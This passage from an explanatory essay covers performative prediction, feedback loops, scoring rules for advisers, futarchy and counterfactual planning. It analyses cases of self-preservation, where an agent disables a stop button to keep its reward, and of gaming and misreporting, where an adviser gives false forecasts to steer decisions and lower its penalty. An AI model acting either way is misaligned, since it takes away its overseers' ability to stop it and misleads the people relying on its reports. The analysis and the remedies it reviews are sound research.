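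In this example, closing the website would immediately return fees to $10. But if tutors also consider what they charged last month when setting fees, the graph needs arrows from each month's outcomes to the next month's. Closing the website today would then have a different result from never having opened it.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of such loops. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying it, or in Pearl's terms from do(θ). A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. A model is *performatively stable* if it fits the data that it brings about better than any other model would:

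θ_S = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_S)} ℓ(z; θ)

Here argmin means "the θ that makes this smallest". Retraining a stable model returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss of all once people have responded to it:

θ_O = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly its slope depends on the data. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The tutors meet this condition when they add half the published figure, but not when they add 1.2 times that figure.

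For the tutors, $20 is both stable and optimal, provided the spread of fees stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal predictions can differ, and the same arithmetic applies to a bank. Suppose the bank lends to two equally large groups, and at ordinary interest rates 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group would default. The bank charges more where it predicts more defaults, so every 10 points its prediction for a group is above 50% adds 2 points to that group's default rate, and every 10 points below 50% subtracts 2.

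| Model | Predicted defaults, riskier group | Actual defaults, riskier group | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private forecast that nobody acts on | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, which pushes their default rates further apart and makes defaults easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish *learning* (fitting present conditions better) from *steering* (moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict). If the bank replaces its stable model with the optimal one, its error on current borrowers rises from 0.188 to 0.194. Once borrowers have responded to the new interest rates, the error falls to 0.183, so the whole gain comes from steering.

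A stable model can also be very inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee can be uninformative. In a version of its example, the outcome is z = 0.75θ and the loss is ½θ² − θz. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so it converges to zero. But the loss of a deployed model on its own data is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so retraining leads to the worst model. Developers wouldn't notice, because a stable model always fits the data collected after its deployment at least as well as any other model does.

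Some systems have no stable model, just as the first epidemic had no correct forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses hospitals that predict which discharged patients will soon return, so that staff can follow up with them. Suppose 40% of a group return without follow-up and 15% return with it, and the hospital follows up if the prediction is above 30%. The prediction then alternates between 40% and 15% each time the model is retrained, and each prediction is wrong once the hospital acts on it. Predicting both the rate with follow-up and the rate without it would end the cycle.

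Stability and accuracy don't show that a model benefits anyone, because they concern only how well its predictions match outcomes. The tutors gain what the parents lose, and both of the bank's models cause extra defaults in the riskier group. Judging a system by its effects requires comparing what happens when it is deployed with what happens when it is not. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework leaves out the case without deployment, so it cannot define the effect of deployment.

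*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) also argues that institutions should judge models by their effects, but it compares those effects with current practice, because nobody can observe the world without the model once it is running. This standard is sensible for deciding whether to replace an old rule, but over time it becomes a before-and-after comparison, with the faults described earlier. An institution could avoid this by not using the model in some randomly chosen offices.

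### Patrols that find crime where they look for it

In some loops the predictions change the records but not the population. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police department with one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, in numbers that reflect past crime records. Each day the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that colour.

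If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, their shares of patrols settle at a random level. Starting from one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and 11% in B, then B eventually gets all the patrols, with probability one. When B's share of the balls is b, the chance that the next new ball is black is

0.11b / (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b))

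This is always greater than b. It is 52.4% when b is 50%, and 90.8% when b is 90%, so B's share keeps rising. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4%. The officer records crimes accurately, but the department treats the number found as a measure of crime, when it also depends on where the officer went.

The correction is to discard some discoveries, and to discard more of them where patrols were more likely. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 go to B. They find 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The department keeps each discovery in A with probability 10%, the share of patrols that went to B, and each discovery in B with probability 90%. On average this leaves 9 from A and 9.9 from B, which is the true ratio of 10 to 11. (Ensign and colleagues note that this is a variant of Horvitz and Thompson's weighting.)

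They also ran simulations based on the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. Survey-based estimates of drug use implied that the busier area should get 56.7% of patrols. The uncorrected urn model eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. They also simulated 300 years of PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities have used. Its estimates varied wildly from run to run without the correction, but fluctuated noisily around the right ratio with it.

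Residents' crime reports don't depend on where the officer went, so including them weakens the loop. If reports and discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and the correction assumes that officers discover it at its true rate. Considerable evidence suggests that reporting is uneven between areas, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their remedy might then fail. As with the hospital's 100 doses, even a perfect forecast of where crime occurs would not show where a patrol would prevent the most crime.

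### Recommender systems in simulations and in the field

Online shops and music services train their recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations influenced. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this feedback loop and found that it made users' behaviour more alike without a corresponding gain in how much they benefited. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool, can isolate the loop by running the same recommender in two ways, either trained once after 50 steps or retrained repeatedly over 100 steps. Both runs include a recommender, so the difference between them is the effect of retraining.

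In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchase records to simulate the feedback loop between recommendations and purchases. The loop made each user's purchases more varied, but purchases as a whole became less varied because demand concentrated on a few popular items. The same group revised the first finding in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), which adds listening records from the music service Last.fm. After filtering, the data covered 1,021 Amazon users and 366 Last.fm users. Simulated users followed a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves. Each user's variety fell over time with every recommender tested, whatever that probability was. However, users who followed recommendations more often could still appear to have more varied consumption at the end of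 the simulation.

Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the gain in individual variety illusory. That conclusion seems too strong, because they also report that following recommendations more often mainly changes the level of variety, not its path over time. If so, much of the decline might occur even if users rarely followed recommendations. It could come from the rule for users' own choices, under which 80% of the options they consider are already popular, either with everyone or with that user.

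Field experiments involve real users but are usually short. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* cites conflicting results from them, including experiments in which recommendations narrowed individuals' choices. One of these, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), tested a shelf of suggested podcasts on Spotify's home screen.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on the social network X, described in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. It involved 4,965 active American users in 2023, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Gauthier and colleagues found that users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump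 as unacceptable. They detected no effect on which party users identified with.

Switching the algorithm off for people who already had it did little to their views, according to Nature Asia. This is partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. In the dated graph, this is an arrow from one round's outcomes to the next. Earlier studies, including a collaboration with Meta, had also found little change when users left an algorithmic feed, but could not show whether the algorithm had already influenced them, according to Scimex. The X experiment measures how a feed affects its users, but not what happens when X retrains the algorithm on their changed behaviour. Evidence for that half of the loop still comes mostly from simulations.

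### The Lucas critique

A version of this problem arises in government policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical pattern estimated under one policy may not hold after the policy changes, because people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do.

Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches people's expectations, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. While the central bank aims for 2% inflation, people expect 2%, so in years when inflation reaches 4%, unemployment is 4%. A forecaster can rely on this pattern as long as the bank keeps its target. But if the bank tries to exploit the pattern by permanently aiming for 4%, people come to expect 4%, and unemployment returns to 5%. The bank could have lowered unemployment with a single surprise, but it can't do so with a regular policy of surprises. In a causal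 model, changing the target also changes the equation for expectations, so the autonomy assumption fails.

Predictive models can also become less accurate when people respond to them. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a model that predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home. Once families learn this, they can buy books to improve their children's scores. The original correlation came from homes where nobody was buying books for that reason, so it may no longer hold.

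Lucas's followers try to model how people form expectations and make choices, so that they can predict responses to an untried rule. Some machine-learning researchers similarly assume that people change their data whenever doing so would leave them better off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that this assumption implies unrealistically abrupt responses, and that if even a small fraction of people don't behave strategically, there may be no stable model. Developers can instead measure the response, which requires recording their predictions as well as the outcomes, and preferably varying the predictions at random. If a prediction is a fixed, smooth function of a person's data, the records may not be enough to separate the prediction's influence from that of the data.

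### Rewarding accuracy over many rounds

Selecting forecasters for accuracy can favour those that steer outcomes, as when the company kept the forecaster that had started bank runs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study the same problem in systems that predict users' clicks over many rounds. Training only on the current round's results usually doesn't reward a system for changing users, because the benefit comes in later rounds. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this holds under *population-based training*, in which many copies of a learner train in parallel and copies of the best periodically replace the worst fifth.

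One test is a game in which cooperating lowers the learner's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. A learner trained only on its current reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners passed this test. With population-based training and large populations, learners often cooperated, even when the selection step used the reward from only one round. Selection could still favor cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is receiving the point for it.

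Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed even without such selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The previous action was a confounder because it influenced both the current action and the current reward, so Q-learning credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had produced.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and how often they came back depended on how much the article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The extra change appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%. The simulation guaranteed some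 drift by design, so the result shows that the choice of training method can increase drift even when the measure of success stays the same.

The proposed remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment, so that any benefit from changing the users went to a different learner. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Later work has asked how much a company could gain from steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called *performative power*:

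P = max_f average over users u of E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ]

Here z(u) is a user's data under the present algorithm, z_f(u) is what the data would have been under another algorithm f, and dist is the distance between them. P is therefore the largest average effect the company could have on its users by changing its algorithm. Under suitable conditions, steering users can improve the company's accuracy by at most a constant times P. A company without such power can improve its accuracy only by learning, and in a simple market model a monopoly has the most power. The same survey cites a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues of generative models, in which feedback led models to exploit their reward, with harmful side effects that accuracy tests did not reveal.

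### Changing people and learning about them

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove upper limits on a model's error when it is trained on a sample of people, then used on the whole population, and people react to its predictions. If m of the n people in the sample react, the limit contains a term that grows with m/n, and repeated retraining on the changed sample can increase it further. In the worst case, the sample behaves as the model predicted while the population does the opposite, so the model appears accurate on the data the developer can check but is wrong about the population.

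Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the result with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Job centres often predict who will stay unemployed and offer training to those at highest risk. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 people (3%) had changed. Treating all of these changes as reactions to a prediction, they calculate with 95% confidence that the model's error on the population is at most 0.30 higher than its error on the sample. The changed records account for 0.29 of this limit, and the limited sample size accounts for 0.01. Predicting 50% for everyone gives an error of 0.69 on the same scale.

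In a second exercise, Rodemann and colleagues simulated sending between 1% and 50% of another 41,585 people to training that always led to a job. The more people the job centre helped, the weaker the guarantee became. They conclude that changing a population trades off against learning about it. They recommend using the model trained before anyone reacted, and using later samples to estimate how strongly people react.

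These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors could be much smaller. The trade-off also applies more to forecasting outcomes than to estimating effects. A job centre that chose some trainees by lottery would change people's prospects while learning what the training does. If it instead trains everyone above a risk threshold, the only comparable untrained people are those just below it.

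## Scoring an adviser whose advice is followed

Decision-makers often get forecasts from someone else, such as a consultant, a betting market or an AI system, and want to reward accuracy. If the forecasts can't affect the outcome, a *proper scoring rule* is enough, because it gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs. With squared error, for example, someone who thinks rain is 30% likely expects the lowest error by saying 30%. When forecasts guide decisions, the decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each option and score the one for the option taken. Forecast-invariance guarantees that each option has a correct forecast, but the adviser may not report it, because its forecasts can influence which option is taken and therefore which forecast is checked.

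Suppose a company can launch product A, which has a 50% chance of success, or product B, which has a 10% chance. An adviser who knows this states a chance for each. The company launches the product with the higher figure and penalises the adviser by the squared error of that forecast. Honest reports lead to A and an expected penalty of 0.25. If the adviser instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the company launches B, and the expected penalty is only

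0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09

The company's chance of success has fallen from 50% to 10%. It will never discover the lie, because it never launches A. After many such decisions, its records would show launches succeeding 10% of the time, as forecast.

For an option with true chance q and forecast F, the expected squared error is

(F − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures the adviser's inaccuracy. The second measures the unpredictability of the option, which is 0.25 for A and 0.09 for B. Ordinary forecasters can't change the second term, but this adviser can lower it by steering the company towards B.

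A different formula for accuracy would not help. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule solves the problem under the following assumptions:

- There is one adviser, who cares only about its score.
- The decision-maker always takes the option with the forecast it likes best.
- The score depends on the result of that option alone.
- The rule is symmetric, which means that swapping the labels of the outcomes (here success and failure) would not change it.

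The rule must also be strict enough that every report with the best expected score leads to the best option and gives its true probability. With two outcomes, a symmetric, strictly proper rule fails this requirement because it gives honest forecasts of 10% and 90% the same expected score, which is higher than the score for an honest 50%. An adviser would therefore rather have the company take a 10% option than a 50% one.

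The adviser in this example has no interest in either product. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) develops scoring rules for advisers who do care which option the decision-maker takes.

If the decision-maker can respond to forecasts in other ways, even the forecast for the option taken may be wrong. Suppose the company launches B whenever the adviser gives it at least a 20% chance, and otherwise launches A. The adviser's expected penalty is 0.10 for claiming 20% for B and 0.25 for being honest. The adviser therefore does better by claiming twice B's true rate, even though the results will reveal the error. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how the decision-maker responds, no ordinary scoring rule reliably elicits correct forecasts even for the options taken.

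According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), the failure occurs because the adviser's report determines which outcome anyone observes. The problem disappears when every outcome is visible whatever action is taken. For example, a small investor can score an adviser's forecasts for two shares by looking up both prices, whichever share they bought.

### Removing the reward for steering

When only one result is visible, the company can change the scoring, how it chooses, or the number of advisers. The table shows the adviser's expected score for an honest report and for one that puts A at 5%. Higher scores are better, and penalties are negative.

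| Scoring method | Honest report | A reported at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Random choice, weighted squared error | −0.34 | −0.54 |
| Payment for the company's success | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy relative to an honest rival | 0 | −0.20 |
| Estimated inaccuracy | 0 | 0 |

In 2011 Chen and colleagues showed that the company can elicit honest forecasts for every option if it chooses each with some nonzero probability and divides the penalty for error by that probability. Suppose it launches the product with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other product 10% of the time. When it launches the less likely product, it multiplies the penalty by ten. The adviser's expected penalty is then the sum of the penalties for errors on A and B, whichever product the company favours, so the adviser cannot gain by steering the choice. Researchers use the same inverse weighting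 to evaluate a policy from logged decisions.

Random choice lowers the company's chance of success from 50% to 46%. Launching B only 1% of the time would lower it less, but would multiply the penalty after a launch of B by 100, which makes the adviser's score erratic. Hudson notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that people often can't commit to taking a terrible option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Training a model this way also takes more data as the probabilities shrink.

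Another approach is to score success and failure differently. With two outcomes, the company could pay the adviser 2F − F² after a success and charge it F² after a failure, where F is the forecast chance of success. If the true chance is q, an honest adviser expects q², which is 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B, so it does best when the company takes A and it reports A's true chance. This works because the formula builds in the company's preference for success. With many possible outcomes, the company would have to say how much it values each.

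In Oesterheld and Conitzer's (2020) scheme, the adviser chooses the option and is rewarded in proportion to the decision-maker's utility. This gives the adviser a reason to choose the best option, but no reason to state probabilities accurately. It could report 99% for A and 2% for B without changing its reward. Hudson objects that people struggle to write down a utility function for a complicated situation, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or how honestly it can report its satisfaction. For example, an AI adviser rewarded according to its user's reported satisfaction could favour options that make the user easier to please.

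Boeken and colleagues show how to recover the probability for the chosen option. If the company knows that the expected utilities of any two options differ by more than some amount Δ, it can pay

utility + Δ · (accuracy score between 0 and 1)

The accuracy score is too small to make recommending a worse option worthwhile, but it still rewards the adviser for correctly stating the chosen option's chance of success. With Δ = 0.3 and an accuracy score of one minus the squared error, the adviser expects a total score of about 0.73 if it is honest, 0.65 if it reports A's chance as 99%, and 0.37 if it steers the company to B. If two options might be almost equally good, though, Δ must be tiny, which makes the reward for accuracy tiny too.

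Hudson proposes asking two or more advisers and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the others. All of them forecast the same option, so q(1 − q) appears in every adviser's error and cancels out. The company believes the most favourable forecast for each option, then launches the option that looks best. If one adviser reports 5% for A and the other reports 50%, the company launches A, and the first adviser loses by 0.45², about 0.20. If both report 5%, the company launches B and both score zero, but either could have gained 0.20 by truthfully reporting 50% for A. An adviser who exaggerates B's chance to 60% gets B launched and loses by 0.25 to an honest rival.

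Hudson proves that if all the advisers know the true probabilities, in every equilibrium (a set of reports that no adviser can improve on by changing its own) the company takes the best option and gets a correct forecast for it. Among symmetric rules, only those whose scores sum to a constant can achieve this. Forecasts for the other options may still be wrong. For example, both advisers could report anything up to 50% for B without lowering their scores. The company can fix this by sometimes choosing at random among several options. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this lets the company leave out options it would never accept.

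The options also need to be specific. A forecaster asked only about restaurants can still influence which dish a diner orders by predicting that the diner won't enjoy the meal. Describing every option in detail makes the list very long, but Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the choice. Without competition, they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions, so they became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about actions in general. The decision-maker's utility stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and utility kept rising. Competition between two differing predictions from the same network also removed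 steering that the network had already learned, and did so faster than removing the reward for steering.

The assumption that the advisers know the same things matters a great deal. Suppose both know that A has a 50% chance, but one has learned that B will certainly fail while the other thinks B has a 60% chance. A company that believes the more favourable forecast launches B. If it averages the forecasts instead, honest reports put B at 30% and it launches A, where the two advisers tie. The better-informed adviser can outscore its rival only if the company launches B, so it does better to report 41% for B, which raises the average to 50.5%. The company then launches B, which fails, and this adviser wins by 0.36 − 0.17 = 0.19. Hudson's experiments included networks that disagreed somewhat and found no dishonesty, but the theorems don't cover advisers who know different things. *Decision-Relevant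 Predictions* (2026) extends joint scoring towards eliciting the simplest information that is enough to make the best choice.

Boeken and colleagues have another solution, which needs only one adviser but several outcomes under the same forecast. They estimate the unpredictability of each option and subtract it. If the company takes an option n times and a share p̂ of these attempts succeed, the penalty for that option is

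(p̂ − F)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

On average this equals (F − q)², even if n is only 2, so to avoid a penalty on average the adviser must be right about any option the company takes. But its expected penalty is zero whether it is honest or steers the company to B, so this method removes the reward for steering without adding a reason to be honest about A. If the company also takes every option some of the time, honesty about all of them becomes strictly better. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this doesn't require the company to know the exact probabilities.

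### Decision markets and futarchy

In a prediction market, many people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast of the event's probability. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which have a contract for each option and refund all trades on the options not taken. Under *futarchy*, his proposal to govern this way, voters or their representatives choose a measure of national welfare, and the government adopts a policy if traders expect higher welfare with it than without it.

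According to Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026), news of a scandal raised the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of the Democratic primary in Maine from 9% to 96%. The party's chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. If the news affected the election only through his candidacy, dividing the 9-point rise by 0.87, the increase in the probability that he would drop out, suggests that his candidacy was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. The post argues that markets conditional on his leaving and on his staying would have shown this difference directly and earlier, and that a decision-maker needs exactly this information.

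But those prices are conditional forecasts. Suppose a candidate would drop out only if the whole party's polling collapsed. Traders would then pay little for a contract on the party winning without him, even if his leaving would help. The objection has five steps:

1. The exchange refunds bets on an option that the decision-maker doesn't take, so a trader gains or loses only if it does take that option.
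2. The trader should therefore pay P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y in the cases where the decision-maker takes option X, and should allow for anything else that is likely to be true in those cases.
3. The decision may depend on facts that the trader doesn't know when betting, and some of those facts may also influence the outcome.
4. Such facts are confounders, so P(Y | X) can differ from P(Y | do(X)).
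5. The decision-maker needs P(Y | do(X)), so taking the option with the higher price can be a mistake.

Anders_H made this objection in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), and the blogger Dynomight made it again in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). In one of Dynomight's examples, traders think that a new chief executive would slightly raise a company's share price, but they have also heard rumours that the chair hates the current chief executive enough to wreck the company. Firing him would suggest that the rumours are true, so the price conditional on firing is low even though the firing itself would help. A board that followed the prices would in effect be using the evidential rule from the smoking lesion.

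Hanson points out in an earlier reply on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that market prices are not simply correlations from a dataset, because traders can use everything they know about causes. This is true, but the refund still gives traders a reason to allow for what a decision would reveal.

Dynomight argues that letting the market decide isn't enough to remove the confounder. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Each coin has a market for contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organisers will flip the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. If traders expect to learn the truth about B before the markets close, a contract on B is worth almost $1 today. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and the contract will pay. If it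 always lands tails, buyers will get their money back. When Bolton Bailey ran this as an experiment, traders bid B far above A.

The organisers may flip the worse coin if they act on the price before the truth is out. If the markets close only afterwards, the organisers flip the better coin and no harm results. Suppose the markets are equally likely to close before or after the truth comes out. Contracts on B are then worth about 74 cents. If B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, its contracts would still be worth 62 cents, more than contracts on A. An early close would then lead the organisers to flip B, even though A has a 60% chance of heads.

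Dynomight also proves that, in a simple market that cancels bets when the final price is too low, no payout formula makes traders always bid their true beliefs. If two traders disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases, they will bid the same, because those cases don't affect their profits. This resembles the adviser's untested forecast for A. It doesn't rule out futarchy, because a market can choose the best option even if some prices are inaccurate.

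### Hanson's reply

Hanson calls the problem *decision selection bias* and says he has discussed it since 1999. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he agrees that prices in the coin examples are badly biased, but attributes the bias to new information appearing after traders set a price and before someone decides. He advises avoiding that order. If nobody knows when the decision will come, one can hold a market just before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

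*Decision Selection Bias*, also on Overcoming Bias, adds that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that isn't in the prices. Hanson therefore recommends letting the market decide directly, or letting people who know what the decision-maker knows trade freely. In his example, the bias makes a company keep a chief executive it should dismiss, but he designed the example as a worst case and finds that the bias rarely reverses the decision when he varies the assumptions.

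*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that a market can create its own confounder even when it makes the decision. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. To put numbers on it, suppose that welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, that the two are equally likely, and that the bull would lower welfare by 5. Traders believe that the market approves such proposals 60% of the time in good times and 40% of the time in bad times.

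| | Bull | No bull |
|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare given the market's decision | 75 | 70 |
| Expected welfare if set by intervention | 70 | 75 |

The market approves the bull because approval is a sign of good times, even though the bull makes everyone worse off. It could likewise reject a useful bailout because a bailout is a sign of crisis. The article argues that such beliefs are self-fulfilling and that no trader can profit by correcting them.

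The last claim seems too strong. Just before the market closes, everyone can see which price is higher. If approval is nearly certain by then, the approval reveals almost nothing, and the approval contract is worth 70. The rejection contract might be stuck at 60, because the exchange is about to refund its holders. But a trader with enough money could bid it up to 71. The market would then reject the bull, and the trader would own contracts worth 75 on average. A commenter on Dynomight's post made the general point that a trader whose bid changes the decision can't treat that decision as evidence of what others have discovered. Dynomight accepted this for a bidder who knows that nobody will bid afterwards, but worried that traders would all wait until the last second.

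Hanson is therefore probably right that the bias depends on information that arrives, or that traders hold back, between the price and the decision. Avoiding the bias is harder than he suggests. A government invites manipulation if it lets the last minutes of trading decide its policy, but if it makes the final decision itself, it can act on information the traders didn't have.

There is little field evidence. In the mid-2000s Ford ran internal markets on whether new car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that features with low and middling prices were greatly overpriced, and that those that traded below their initial price never reached the required level of interest. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign that it had merit. However, Ford never showed some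 of the features to customers and may have cancelled those markets, so the overpricing could have another cause.

### Deciding by lottery

Randomisation, as in a medical trial, breaks the link between a decision and what it reveals. Hanson suggests that a futarchy could randomly reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, which is less harmful than adopting bad ones at random. He expects this to produce good estimates of what happens without a proposal. But if the market would accept half of all proposals, only about one rejection in 21 would be random, so the price conditional on rejection would hardly change. As a commenter on Hanson's post pointed out, the bets would need to be conditional on the decision being random.

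*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* describes a scheme that does this (EDT is evidential decision theory). The exchange refunds every bet with probability 99.9%, and the decision-maker is then free to use the prices. In the other 0.1% of cases, a lottery picks the option and the bets pay out. Traders make or lose money only when the lottery decides, and its pick doesn't depend on anything about the world, so the right price for each option is P(Y | do(X)). Dynomight had proposed a version in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022).

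The main drawback is that traders rarely get paid. If a $10,000 subsidy would attract traders to an ordinary market, the sponsor would have to offer $10 million here, but would pay it only one time in a thousand. The post's author expects insurers to cover that risk for little more than $10,000. Alternatively, a sponsor could run 1,000 markets, announce that one chosen at random will count, and let traders use the same money in all of them. Critics reply that traders will want extra compensation for the small chance of a payout and for tying up their money.

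Manipulation is a more serious worry. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives an example in which two firms bid for a government contract. A lottery decides between them 1% of the time, and otherwise officials pick the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad firm that keeps its price higher wins the contract through the officials 79% of the time, but its bets settle only when the lottery picks it, which happens 0.5% of the time. It would break even if it lost up to 158 times the value of the contract then. Defenders answer that honest traders can profit by betting against the firm, and that if everyone raises their stakes in proportion to the long odds, the expected cost of manipulation is the same as in an ordinary market. That is correct on average, but it requires traders willing to risk very large sums for a rare payout.

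The article also claims that once officials respond to these prices, traders must again allow for what the decision reveals. This doesn't follow for a trader who cares only about the bets, because the exchange refunds those bets whenever officials make the decision.

A decision-maker can give a very bad option a smaller chance in the lottery, provided the chances don't depend on the prices. But the method works only for choices that someone can make at random. A company that fears a lawsuit can't use it to learn what would happen if a rival sued, because the company can't make the rival decide by lottery.

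## Counterfactual planning: choosing actions in a deliberately altered model of the world

A scoring rule can remove an adviser's reward for steering a decision, and changing the model an agent plans with can also remove an unwanted incentive. In earlier examples, agents did badly because they had a wrong model of what their actions cause, and the remedy was a better model. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) instead proposes making the model wrong on purpose. The agent learns a model of the real world, and a program set up by its designer alters that model to produce a *planning world*. The agent works out the best action in the planning world, then performs it in the real one.

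Counterfactual planning is mainly meant to keep people able to stop or correct a powerful agent. Designers will probably get an agent's goal slightly wrong and want to fix it later. But an agent that is stopped usually achieves less of its goal, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped. It no longer has that reason if it plans using a model of the world in which nothing can stop it.

### Two diagrams and a definition

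Holtman specifies each agent with two causal graphs. The *learning world* diagram shows what really happens. At each step the agent observes the state s of its environment and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The agent adds all three to a record o. A learning system 𝓛 turns the record into a prediction function L, which should approximate the real effects of actions:

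L = 𝓛(o), with L(s′ | s, a) ≈ P(s′ | s, do(a))

The *planning world* diagram describes a projection inside the agent's computer. It starts from the present state, uses L to predict each later state, and adds a reward R at every step. The best policy in this world, π*, is the one with the highest expected utility

U = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. An *agent definition* joins the two diagrams:

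π(o, s) = π*(s)

The real agent does whatever the best policy would do in the planning world. It then observes the real result, updates L and builds a new planning world for the next step.

If the planning world is simply the learned model, Holtman calls the agent a *factual planner*. A deliberate inaccuracy makes it a *counterfactual planner*. (The name is a little misleading, because these planning worlds mostly need only interventions in Pearl's sense. The designer replaces some of the equations and looks forward from the present.)

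The simplest example is an agent that plans as if the world will end after N steps. It keeps acting indefinitely, but never considers rewards more than N steps away. With N = 10, it won't spend eleven steps building a machine that produces reward only once it is finished. Its overseers therefore don't have to look as far ahead to understand the purpose of its actions, and a mistake in the reward function about the distant future does no immediate harm.

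### The stop button

Suppose an agent has two steps of work, each with a reward of 10. There is a 50% chance that someone will press a stop button after the first step and end the work. The agent can disable the button beforehand, but doing so reduces its total reward by 1.

A factual planner disables the button because it expects 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 if it does and 10 + ½ × 10 = 15 if it doesn't. Holtman's *safety interlock agent* plans in a world where people can still press the button, but pressing it doesn't stop the agent. It expects 20 from leaving the button alone and 19 from disabling it, so it leaves the button alone.

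| | Leave the button | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning world with the button's effect | 15 | 19 |
| Planning world without the button's effect | 20 | 19 |
| Real average | 15 | 19 |

The factual planner would disable the button whenever the chance of a press exceeded 10%. The counterfactual planner would leave it alone even if a press were certain, as long as disabling it had some downside. If there were no downside, the two options would tie, and the design has no rule for choosing between them.

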